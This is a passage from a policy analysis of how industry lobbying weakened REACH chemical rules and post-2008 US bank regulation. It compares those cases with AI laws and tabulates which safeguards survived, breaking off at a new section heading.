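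Germany, which accounted for about a quarter of EU chemical production, was the industry's most important ally. In August 2003 its environment and economy ministers, the chemical industry and the chemical workers' union IG BCE jointly asked the Commission to amend the draft (Agence Europe, *German government, chemical industry and trade unions*, 2003). The union's support made it harder to dismiss the warnings about jobs as corporate self-interest.

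On 20 September 2003, after a summit in Berlin, Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder wrote to the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, warning of "risks of deindustrialization" (Leblond, 2003, *European Commission presents draft legislation for chemicals regulation*). They also wanted the Competitiveness Council, where industry ministers meet, to play an effective role in handling the law, as Denmark's prime minister confirmed in a parliamentary answer (Jespersen and Rasmussen, 2003, *Spm. nr. S 836*). That request may have mattered as much as the warning, since industry ministers were likely to be more sympathetic than environment ministers. Two days later, most industry ministers asked the Commission not to create more red tape (Agence Europe, 2003, *Most industry ministers confirm hostility to draft legislation on chemical products*).

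Leblond wrote that the Commission "whittled down" its draft under industry lobbying and the three leaders' intervention. The leaders' letter itself is unlikely to have produced the technical changes. The consultation had closed on 10 July, and the press was reporting the polymer exemption by 25 September, five days after the leaders wrote. Officials could hardly have rewritten a 1,200-page draft in five days, so they had probably settled most of the changes already. The letter may have discouraged the Commission from reversing them. The governments had also been lobbying before their leaders signed it.

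### The American campaign

The US government lobbied against REACH on behalf of American industry. The main record is *A Special Interest Case Study* (2004), by the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform. It is usually called the Waxman report, after Henry Waxman, the Democratic congressman who commissioned it. His staff wrote it in an election year using documents from an environmental group, so its conclusions warrant some caution, but it quotes official cables and emails at length.

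In a March 2002 cable, Secretary of State Colin Powell told 36 diplomatic posts outside the EU to raise concerns about the plan, warning that $8.8 billion worth of products were at risk of bans or severe restrictions. The figure came from a draft study in which the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, assumed that the EU could ban imports of computers and other goods. Waxman's staff found no sign that the government had checked the figure.

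A year later, a US trade official asked the chemical industry and the chipmaker Intel for "themes" to use against REACH. They supplied 11, and all 11 appeared in a cable that Powell sent to posts in the EU on 29 April 2003. One theme was that "articles", finished goods such as toys and textiles, "should be exempted". The cable suggested excluding "most constituents of articles" or easing the rules for them. These documents are very strong evidence that industry shaped the US government's position.

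The evidence that this position changed the European proposal is weaker. The Commission exempted polymers, relaxed the rules on articles and promised a new impact assessment, all of which the US government had requested. But European companies wanted much the same, and in its own account the Commission credits both European industry and foreign trade partners.

Some European actions that matched American aims were probably not the result of American lobbying. An email about the American strategy in April 2003 argued that only "other Ministers or Heads of State" could take on the EU's environment commissioner, and five months later Blair, Chirac and Schröder wrote their letter. But their three countries produced about 57 percent of the EU's chemicals, so they hardly needed American encouragement. In March 2002, the US ambassador in Berlin reported that a German position paper "echoes many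 of our positions". The paper appeared only three days after American officials had met their German counterparts, so the Germans had probably written much of it before the meeting.

In its report on 2003, the American Chemistry Council said that its efforts, including a "major intervention by the U.S. government", had brought "significant concessions". In public, its president had dismissed the changes as "a few perfunctory adjustments", according to *US chemical makers ask EU to revise new chemicals proposal*. An association has reason to boast to its members and to complain to officials, so neither statement is a good guide to how much it achieved.

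### Forecast and actual costs

Industry's most alarming forecasts came from studies by two consultancies, Arthur D. Little for the Federation of German Industries (BDI) in December 2002 and Mercer for the French chemical industry in March 2003. In Arthur D. Little's worst scenario, Germany would lose 2.35 million jobs.

The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) describes how such large losses were supposed to arise. Testing would make some chemicals unprofitable, so producers would withdraw them. Manufacturers that depended on those chemicals would have to change their products or accept lower quality, and the damage would spread along the supply chain. A producer might stop making a cheap dye without realising that a line of fabrics depended on it.

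The Commission accepted that this could happen in some cases, especially where companies kept their recipes secret. But it argued that a customer who really needed a chemical would normally pay more for it, share the cost of the tests or find a cheaper substitute. It therefore expected companies to withdraw only 1 to 2 percent of substances. It put the direct cost to the chemical industry at €2.3 billion over 11 years, and the total cost, including industries that use chemicals, at €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion.

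These figures were for the reduced proposal. In a statement reproduced by SeedQuest, the Commission said its changes after the consultation had cut the estimated cost by 80 percent, which implies the May 2003 draft would have cost more than €10 billion. Industry was right that the draft was expensive, even if its forecasts of the wider damage were far too high.

The Waxman report cites Commission estimates that REACH could prevent 2,200 to 4,300 cases of occupational cancer a year and bring health benefits worth about $61 billion over 30 years. These estimates were very uncertain because nobody knew how harmful most of the untested chemicals were.

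The Commission's estimate of direct costs was roughly the right size but probably too low. In its 2018 review of REACH, the Commission put the cost of the first two of three registration rounds at more than €2 billion. Companies had registered about 21,500 substances by the final deadline, well short of the White Paper's rough estimate of 30,000. Companies may have withdrawn some substances, but the estimate was too rough to conclude that REACH removed nearly a third of chemicals from the market.

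Employment in Germany rose by several million between 2007 and 2018. This does not fully settle the argument about the forecasts, because both studies came out before the consultation draft and assessed a different plan from the law that companies eventually had to follow. If a frightening forecast persuades legislators to weaken a law, nobody can find out what economic effects the stronger version would have had. Still, the forecast loss of 2.35 million jobs is so far from what happened that the weakening of the law is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

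### What survived, and why

The central parts of REACH survived. Companies still had to register older substances or stop selling them, and producers had to supply the evidence. Companies also need authorisation to use listed substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. To get it, they must show that they can adequately control the risk or, if they can't, that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. According to Mokhiber's *U.S. Bullies Europeans on Chemical Testing*, Joseph DiGangi, who wrote an environmental group's report on the American campaign, complained that the plan was moving "closer to the White House" but acknowledged that authorisation had survived.

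Industry had not given up on changing more. In October 2003, CEFIC's president, Eggert Voscherau, still called the plans "unacceptable", European Sources Online's *Draft EU rules for chemicals ‘still do not work’* (2003) reports. Several things protected the core of the law:

- **The old system was hard to defend.** Authorities had selected only about 140 older substances for full risk assessment, and even industry welcomed the idea that companies should take more responsibility for the safety of their chemicals.
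- **The consultation had limits.** The Commission asked whether its draft was workable "without calling into question the scope and objectives" of the system. This directed complaints towards the amount of data and away from whether companies should supply any.
- **Both legislators had backed reform early.** In 2001 the Council asked for a stronger text, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and Parliament supported a single system for old and new chemicals by 242 votes to 196, as the European Parliament's *Human health, environment, sustainable development* (2001) records. A Commission that abandoned the core would have had trouble getting its proposal adopted.
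- **Companies also gained something.** REACH raised the threshold for new substances from 10 kg to one tonne. More than half of the new substances that companies had notified under the old rules were below one tonne.

REACH made the rules stricter for old chemicals and looser for many new ones, so companies that developed new products had some reason to prefer it to the previous system.

### The revision that the Commission dropped

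In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH as part of a chemicals strategy. Campaigners wanted stricter rules. The plans included registration for some polymers, which would have partly reversed the 2003 exemption. The Commission postponed its proposal several times. In September 2025 its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected a first version, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

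Some member states asked for the revision that October, but the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, had no date to give them, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*. On 27 April 2026 she told Parliament's environment committee that the Commission would not present a proposal. "The timing for that is not now", she said, according to The Daily Tribune's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules*, which also reports that the industry was suffering from high energy costs and Asian competition.

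Chemical industry groups supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). The outcome therefore matched the industry's position. The board's rejection gave the Commission a separate reason to stop, although the Commission could have improved the proposal and tried again. Energy prices and Asian competition were real difficulties for the industry, but they are weak arguments against collecting safety data on polymers, because a revision could have given companies several years to comply.

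By September 2026, polymer registration no longer appeared to be under consideration (Lorusso, *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, 2026). The Commission can still amend REACH's technical annexes without a new law. It might, for instance, require companies to account for people's exposure to many chemicals at once, since REACH mostly assesses one substance at a time. The Commission also continues to restrict individual substances. *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (EU Chemicals Platform, 2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted since 2022. A separate package to simplify other chemicals laws moved ahead, and Parliament voted on it in October 2026 (EPRS, *Plenary round-up*, 2026).

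### Parallels with AI

The leaders of large states intervened late in both cases. Blair, Chirac and Schröder wrote in 2003, five weeks before the Commission's proposal, and France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models weeks before the AI Act deal in 2023. Lost competitiveness was the main warning each time, and the company heads who lobbied over machinery in 2026 warned of deindustrialisation, as the three leaders had. But the chemical industry directly employed 1.7 million people when the Commission wrote its White Paper, whereas Mistral and Aleph Alpha were start-ups that their governments valued mostly for what they might become. Tonnage thresholds also go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds, since five tonnes of a chemical is no more dangerous now than it was in 2006.

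## Banking: size thresholds and exemptions after the 2008 crisis

In 2015 Silicon Valley Bank asked Congress to raise the size at which American banks came under stricter supervision. Congress raised it in 2018, and the bank collapsed in 2023. This is closer to a test of what happens when legislators relax a threshold than anything in the history of REACH, although experts still disagree about the result.

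The threshold came from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act left federal agencies to write hundreds of detailed rules. Banks could therefore lobby Congress over the act, the agencies over the rules, and then Congress again to change the act.

### The $50 billion threshold

Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups had to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. They also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets, and plan how to wind themselves up if they failed.

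Even some supporters of strict rules thought $50 billion was too low, since the largest American banks were about 50 times that size. Daniel Tarullo, then the Fed governor in charge of bank regulation, suggested $100 billion in 2014. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, also wanted a higher threshold. He joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015 but said he had reached that view before then.

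SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, made his request in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in March 2015. The bank had about $40 billion in assets and was growing, so it expected to cross the threshold soon. Becker argued that a bank like his did not endanger the financial system, and that compliance would divert resources from financing technology companies.

The 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion. It freed banks with less than $100 billion in assets from the stricter standards but let the Fed apply them to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Congressional Budget Office had warned that the bill would slightly increase the small chance of a large bank failing or of a financial crisis.

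The new threshold is a matched outcome, since many regional banks had asked for an increase. Tarullo's suggestion shows that an increase also had support inside the Fed before Becker testified. The size of the increase is harder to justify. The US economy grew by about 37 percent in nominal terms between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that kept pace would have reached about $69 billion. Congress set the threshold far above both that figure and the one Tarullo suggested.

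In October 2019 the Fed used its discretion to write light rules for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. These banks had to take the Fed's stress test only every two years, and most were exempt from the standard liquidity requirement, which makes banks hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. SVB had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019. It more than doubled in size over the next two years and entered this category in 2021, but its first stress test was not due until 2024.

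### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology companies, which deposited a lot of money in 2020 and 2021, when they were raising large sums from investors. The bank put much of it into long-term bonds at low interest rates. These bonds lose value when rates rise, because new bonds pay more. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses about a fifth of its market value if rates rise to 4 percent. A bank that holds the bond until it matures still gets all its money back, but it can do so only if depositors don't withdraw too much money first.

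SVB's depositors had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

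SVB had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, which was below the new threshold but four times the old one. Two days after regulators closed the bank, the government guaranteed all its deposits to protect the wider financial system, although Becker had said SVB did not endanger that system.

### How much did the weaker rules matter?

The Fed published its own review of SVB's failure on 28 April 2023. Its announcement (Federal Reserve 2023) lists the bank's board and managers as the first cause. The second and third are that supervisors did not fully appreciate SVB's weaknesses and did too little about the ones they found. The Fed's *Key Takeaways* describes the fourth cause as the 2019 rules combined with less assertive supervision.

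The Fed calculated that under the earlier rules SVB would have fallen short of the standard liquidity requirement by about 9 percent in December 2022 and 17 percent in February 2023. To comply, the bank would have had to hold more liquid assets before the run began.

However, the Fed found that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to a passage quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

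That caution seems right. The withdrawals of 9 March and those expected the next day came to about four-fifths of SVB's deposits, far more than the liquidity requirement assumes a bank will lose in a month. Stress tests at the time mostly modelled recessions in which interest rates fall, which would have made SVB's bonds look safer than they were. SVB could also leave unrealised losses on its bonds out of its capital. But even the stricter rules for the largest banks counted only losses on bonds a bank might sell, and most of SVB's losses were on bonds it planned to keep until they matured.

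Stricter rules could therefore have helped mainly by forcing SVB to deal with its problems in 2022, when it might still have raised money from calm investors. The rules would have made little difference by 9 March 2023.

The case against the managers is stronger. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes the Fed's description of SVB as "a textbook case of mismanagement". The Fed also found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, by the think tank American Action Forum, instead stresses inflation and the Fed's tightening of financial conditions. Higher rates caused the losses on the bonds, but they affected every bank, and very few failed.

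Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on supervisors and the bank's management (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). She hired a consulting firm, Starling, to investigate the failure again and presented its first findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. Starling found that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake. Bowman said the 2018 law's mandate to relax the rules had not caused the supervisors' delays.

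The people behind both reviews had a stake in the findings. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, led the first and favoured stricter rules. Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report* reports her complaint that no other board member had reviewed it before publication. But Bowman had voted for the 2019 rules herself. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal objected that Randal Quarles, who designed those rules, had recently chaired another report for Starling.

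Barr's review deserves more weight, mainly because it is public, while the Fed has not released Starling's full report. The senators add that the Fed's inspector general also named the 2019 rules as a contributing cause. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bowman's statement concerns why supervisors acted slowly. Even if she is right, SVB was still exempt from a liquidity requirement it would have failed. The weaker rules most likely contributed to the collapse, but less than the bank's managers and supervisors did.

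### The swap-dealer threshold

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for ones that change with market rates. Swaps spread losses between financial companies in 2008, so Dodd-Frank required swap dealers to register and follow rules on capital, reporting and the treatment of customers. The law exempted firms that did only a small amount of dealing but left two agencies, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, to set the threshold.

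In December 2010 the agencies proposed a limit of $100 million in swaps over 12 months. In April 2012 they adopted a limit of $8 billion, 80 times as much. Both figures refer to notional value, the amount used to calculate the parties' payments, which is usually much larger than the payments themselves. An energy trader selling customers $10 million swaps would have reached the proposed limit after ten, but under the adopted limit it could sell nearly 800 a year without registering.

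Energy companies and banks had both complained that the proposed figure was too low. They had a good argument, because the full set of dealer rules would have made little sense for a company that mainly sells gas and offers a few swaps to help customers fix their prices. The agencies discussed these comments at length when they published the final rule, which ties the increase to the consultation but not to any particular company. The comments do not explain why the limit had to be 80 times higher.

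The agencies presented $8 billion as a starting level that would normally fall to $3 billion after about five years. The CFTC postponed the reduction twice and in November 2018 made the higher figure permanent. By then it had better data, which showed that registered dealers took part in nearly all interest-rate and credit swaps but in a smaller share of commodity swaps, where the energy companies had lobbied. Because a few very large banks do most of the dealing, the high threshold did less damage than the jump from $100 million suggests.

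### Citigroup's text

The evidence for the third provision is much better. Dodd-Frank barred federal support, such as deposit insurance and emergency loans, for banks that dealt in certain riskier swaps. In practice, banks would have had to move this business into separate companies. The provision was meant to stop banks from making risky trades backed by a government guarantee.

In 2013 the House of Representatives considered a bill to let banks keep almost all of these swaps. The New York Times obtained emails showing that Citigroup had drafted recommendations for the bill. By the newspaper's count, about 70 of the 85 lines in the committee's bill reflected those recommendations. Legislators had copied two crucial paragraphs almost word for word, making two words plural.

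The House passed the bill in October 2013 by 292 votes to 122, but the Senate did not take it up. In December 2014 legislators put largely the same provision into a spending bill of about 1,600 pages that Congress had to pass to avoid a government shutdown. The Washington Post reported that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called legislators to urge them to support the provision. Opponents could not remove it without delaying the whole budget, and President Obama signed the spending bill into law.

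This outcome can be attributed to Citigroup's lobbying. The text contains wording copied from the bank, internal emails show how it reached the committee, and the final law includes the change the bank requested.

The emails show who wrote the exemption, but not how Congress would have voted without Citigroup. Seventy Democrats voted for the House bill, and Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chair, had criticised the original rule in 2010 because moving swaps out of banks could make the swaps harder to supervise. Some legislators probably agreed with him and were glad to have a draft. For nearly all provisions of AI laws, the public record does not show who wrote the text.

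### Measuring influence across many decisions

Individual cases can mislead because journalists look for the most striking ones. Researchers have therefore also counted meetings, votes and rule changes.

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec studied the Volcker rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that stops banks from trading for their own profit, in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013). She used federal agencies' records of their meetings between July 2010, when the act passed, and October 2011, when the agencies proposed the detailed rule. Banks, their associations and their law firms accounted for more than 90 percent of the meetings. The public took part far more in the written consultation, which drew about 8,000 letters, but most were copies of a form letter and gave officials little help with technical questions.

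Industry's share was higher than the 78 percent that Corporate Europe Observatory counted for the European Commission's meetings on AI in 2023. Both figures measure access, and Krawiec did not estimate how much the meetings changed the rule.

Deniz Igan and Prachi Mishra, economists at the International Monetary Fund, came closer to measuring an effect in *Wall Street, Capitol Hill, and K Street* (2014). They combined records of the financial industry's lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2006 with votes in Congress, and looked for legislators who changed position between bills on the same subject. A legislator was more likely to switch in favour of deregulation when the industry spent more on lobbying and when its lobbyists had connections to the legislator. Lobbying also seemed to work better when the lobbyist had once worked for the legislator.

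Studying vote switches is useful because a legislator's fixed beliefs cannot explain a change of vote. But lobbyists do not choose their targets at random. If they concentrate on legislators who are already wavering, the study would find a link between lobbying and switching even if some of those legislators would have switched anyway. The study also covers the years before the crisis, when few voters cared about bank regulation, so the effect may have been smaller after 2008.

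In *From failure to failure* (2012), the political scientist Ranjit Lall compared the aims and results of Basel II, the second set of international bank rules agreed by the central banks and supervisors on the Basel Committee. The committee had wanted to keep the overall level of capital about the same and treat banks of different sizes fairly. Instead, large banks won permission to calculate their own risks with internal models, which smaller banks could seldom afford. In a trial with 26 American banks, the new method cut the median bank's minimum capital by 26 percent.

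Lall attributes this to timing. Large international banks knew the committee's members and got involved before there was a public draft. By the time other groups could comment, the main choices were hard to reverse. This explanation fits the sequence of events well, but Lall traced only one set of negotiations, which is not enough to establish how often early access produces such results. Lall also expected the third set of rules, Basel III, to fail for similar reasons. That was too pessimistic, since Basel III raised the minimum for banks' best-quality capital from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 7 percent including a buffer.

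### The Basel "endgame"

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. If a bank makes $100 in loans with $10 of capital and $90 of deposits, it can lose $10 and still repay its depositors in full. More capital makes failure less likely, but banks say it also makes lending more expensive.

In July 2023 US regulators proposed implementing the last part of Basel III, known as the endgame. The proposal covered banks with at least $100 billion in assets, so it would have undone part of the relief banks of SVB's size received in 2019. Banks responded with one of the largest campaigns against a financial regulation in years, including television advertisements during football games.

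| Version | Regulators' plan for required capital |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | 16 percent more for the affected banking groups |
| September 2024 | 9 percent more for the largest banks |
| March 2026 | About 5 percent less for large banks |

The first two figures are from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and the third is from the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026). They cover somewhat different groups of banks, but they all point in the same direction. The March 2026 proposals also withdrew the 2023 version, as R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) explains.

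Many industry requests are documented. In a joint statement described by the ABA Banking Journal, the American Bankers Association and 15 other business groups asked for "common sense adjustments" to the Basel rules, the surcharge on the largest banks, stress tests and leverage requirements. Bowman (2026) told the Senate she was considering changes to the same four parts of the capital framework. This overlap is little evidence of influence, because the four parts make up the whole framework and the Fed had begun revising some of them earlier.

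The first reduction is easier to attribute to outside pressure than the second. Barr, who had proposed the 16 percent increase, announced the lower figure after the consultation and said he was responding to the comments. Between the 2024 and 2026 versions, however, Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and Bowman, who had opposed the 2023 proposal from the start, replaced Barr as vice chair. *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025), signed by nearly all Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, also urged regulators not to restrict credit unnecessarily. The industry's arguments were reaching officials who already agreed with them, so the election probably explains more of the second change than lobbying does.

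The rules were not yet final in the first week of December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Fed would finish them shortly. The board scheduled its vote for 10 December, according to the investor newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). The package would also raise the threshold at which banks need extra capital for trading risks, from $1 billion in trading assets and liabilities to $5 billion.

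Regulators were cutting requirements overall, but one of their proposed changes would make the rules stricter to close a gap that SVB's failure had exposed. Gayed reports that banks with more than $100 billion in assets would gradually have to count the unrealised losses that SVB could leave out of its capital.

In September 2026 regulators also raised from $3 billion to $6 billion the size below which a bank can qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every year, the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (2026) reports. The Fed is working on a proposal to adjust the dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks hope the Fed will link the triggers for stricter capital rules to economic growth. There is a good case for this, because otherwise a bank can cross a threshold without growing relative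 to the economy. Automatic adjustment would also remove the usual excuse for a much bigger increase, provided regulators start from a sensible figure.

### What remains of the post-crisis rules

American banks are still much better protected against losses than they were before 2008. For the large banks in the Fed's stress tests, the average ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets rose from 5.5 percent in early 2009 to more than 12 percent by the end of 2016. A 5 percent cut in requirements would reverse only a small part of that increase. A bank now required to hold 12 percent, for example, would have to hold 11.4 percent.

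The eight largest and most connected American banks must also still meet a surcharge, an additional capital requirement that grows with the risk their failure would pose to the financial system. The 2018 law did not change the surcharge, and the Fed is now recalculating it, not abolishing it. Stress tests also remain, although the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 in September 2026 to average their results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes requirements more predictable for banks but delays the full effect of a bad result.

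### Comparison with AI law

Congress passed strict banking rules after the 2008 crisis, then raised the main size threshold in 2018, when fewer people were paying attention. Fixed thresholds have caused a similar argument in AI law. The EU's compute threshold covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper, much as the $50 billion threshold covered more banks as the economy grew. In both cases, companies have a fair reason to ask for some increase, which also gives them an opportunity to ask for a much larger one. Legislators can check such requests by calculating how large an increase the underlying change justifies. In 2018, economic growth alone would have justified raising the bank threshold to $69 billion.

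Unlike the bank rules, which followed losses that voters remembered, most AI laws rest on predictions of harm. Their opponents therefore did not have to wait for memories of a crisis to fade before pushing for weaker rules. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 before the bill passed, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they took effect.

Banking regulators also know far more about what they regulate than AI regulators do. Banks report their assets every quarter, and after SVB failed, investigators could calculate its liquidity shortfall to the percentage point. If a model just below a compute threshold helped someone carry out a cyberattack, investigators might never find out which model it was, let alone whether the testing its developer had avoided would have revealed the danger. A threshold that is too high could therefore go uncorrected for much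 longer in AI than in banking.

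## Which safeguards survived

Companies and governments weakened most of the safeguards in these cases but abolished fairly few. The table compares each safeguard in early December 2026 with the strongest version that an institution had adopted or formally proposed. Several safeguards were not in the first drafts, so the losses look larger here than they would in a comparison with those drafts.

| Law | Safeguard | Result | Main reason |
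|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Delayed | Technical standards were late |
| EU AI Act | Automatic high-risk status for every listed use | Narrowed | Parliament and the Council both wanted a filter |
| EU AI Act | Registration of exempted systems | Kept, with a shorter form | Abolishing it would have saved very little |
| EU AI Act | AI requirements for cars, through vehicle law | Kept, without a deadline | Legislators never seriously disputed this route |
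| EU AI Act | Direct duties for AI in machinery | Narrowed | Germany pressed for it as a deadline approached |
| EU AI Act | Risk duties for all foundation models | Narrowed | France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Kept | Copyright holders probably lobbied for it |
| EU AI Act | Documentation of open-source models | Narrowed | Outsiders can examine an open model |
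| EU AI Act | Outside evaluation of models | Narrowed | Legislators left it to a voluntary code |
| EU AI Act | Ban on live face recognition by police | Narrowed | Governments wanted exceptions |
| EU AI Act | Ban on "nudifier" tools | Kept | The Grok image scandal |
| EU AI Act | Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Narrowed and delayed | The Council's version had none |
| EU AI Act | Staff training in AI | Narrowed | The Commission wanted to cut costs |
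| EU | AI Liability Directive | Removed | The Commission foresaw no agreement |
| California | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Removed | The governor vetoed the bill |
| California | Published safety frameworks | Kept | Leading developers already had them |
| California | Independent audits | Removed | Legislators wanted to satisfy opponents |
| New York | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Removed | The governor wanted to match California |
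| Colorado | Duty to prevent discrimination by AI | Removed | The governor, companies and federal government wanted changes |
| Colorado | Transparency for people affected | Delayed | The legislature rewrote the law before it took effect |
| US federal law | States' power to regulate AI | Kept | A moratorium threatened too many organised groups |
| REACH | "No data, no market" | Kept | Hardly anyone defended the old system |
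| REACH | Toxicity data for small volumes | Narrowed | Tests cost a lot per tonne |
| REACH | Registration of polymers | Removed | Industry and trade partners called it excessive |
| US banking | Higher capital than before 2008 | Kept | Voters remembered the losses |
| US banking | Stricter supervision above $50 billion | Narrowed | Even some supporters of strict rules thought the threshold too low |
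| US banking | Separation of risky swaps from insured banks | Narrowed | Citigroup drafted the exemption |

Eleven of the 27 safeguards became narrower and six disappeared. Four of the six removals were in American states, and a governor was involved in each. A governor can veto a whole bill, which gives opponents one person to persuade. In the European Union, three institutions have to agree on a text, so they more often narrow a disputed safeguard than remove it.

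### The AI Act's banned practices

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned eight practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the mass collection of photos from the internet for face-recognition databases. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the limit for most other breaches.

Governments weakened these bans more than companies did. In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban live face recognition in public places, with no exceptions. Article 5 of the adopted Act lets police use the technology to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They can also use it to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking.

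The Council's 2022 position already contained exceptions of this kind. Governments also obtained a general exemption for national security, which was not in the Commission's first draft. Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards as well, but the final ban covers only workplaces and schools.

The police exceptions are poor evidence of industry influence. Companies that sell face recognition benefit from them, but governments had their own reasons to want them. Industry did rather badly where the bans apply to companies. The Commission's draft prohibited social scoring only by public authorities, and the adopted Act extends the ban to private companies. The police exceptions are also slightly narrower than in the draft, which had a longer list of crimes and a lower sentence threshold of three years.

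### The "nudifier" ban

"Nudifier" tools turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude images. The Commission's omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not mention them. That winter, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes, in millions of cases according to Caroli. Parliament and the member governments then acted.

Under the ban, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, companies may not market an AI system whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not market a system that lacks reasonable safety measures against such material, and users may not use a system to make it. The ban covers images, video and audio, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

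The rule on safety measures matters most, because Grok is a general chatbot and making nude images is not its stated purpose. A developer could be breaking the law if its tool blocks an obvious request but fulfills a slightly reworded one. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much protection is reasonable, which will be especially hard for open-weight image models because users can remove the safeguards.

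The scandal clearly led to the ban. But Caroli notes that other EU and national laws already covered part of the problem, and few established companies would want to defend nudifier tools in public. So the case is weaker evidence that a scandal can save a safeguard that is expensive for large companies.

### Impact assessments, training and liability

Parliament's 2023 text would have required nearly every organisation that uses a high-risk system to first assess how the system might affect people's fundamental rights. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's version contained this duty. The adopted Act limits it to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, does not have to write an assessment.

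Private employers gained a lot from this change. However, a compromise between an institution that wanted the assessment and one that had not proposed it would probably have produced roughly the same result, so the change is weak evidence of lobbying.

The omnibus then delayed the duty by 16 months, to December 2027. The Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template that organisations must use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They will also have to send the results to the authorities. The template could make a real difference if it asks specific questions, such as which groups a system rejects most often, because these are harder to answer with generalities.

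The Act also requires companies to train staff who work with AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Parliament and the Council kept a duty but weakened it. The new text, quoted in *AI literacy* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy".

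White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. This probably makes little practical difference, since the original duty already applied only "to their best extent". An employer that shows its staff a 20-minute video can now more easily argue that it has complied, but the old wording also left some room for that argument.

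None of the AI Liability Directive survived. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. A claimant normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company's software. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the company's fault led to what the AI did.

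In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Technology associations had wanted this, but some governments also doubted that the directive was needed. The EU had recently extended its general law on defective products to software. Vice-President Vance criticised European regulation in Paris that same week, but the Commission must have prepared its plans earlier.

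The product law covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not discrimination. A job applicant rejected by a biased program has to rely on discrimination law, which eases the burden of proof only once the applicant can show some facts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the directive, says the EU has neglected AI liability. Other members have proposed adding liability rules.

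### Why some safeguards survive
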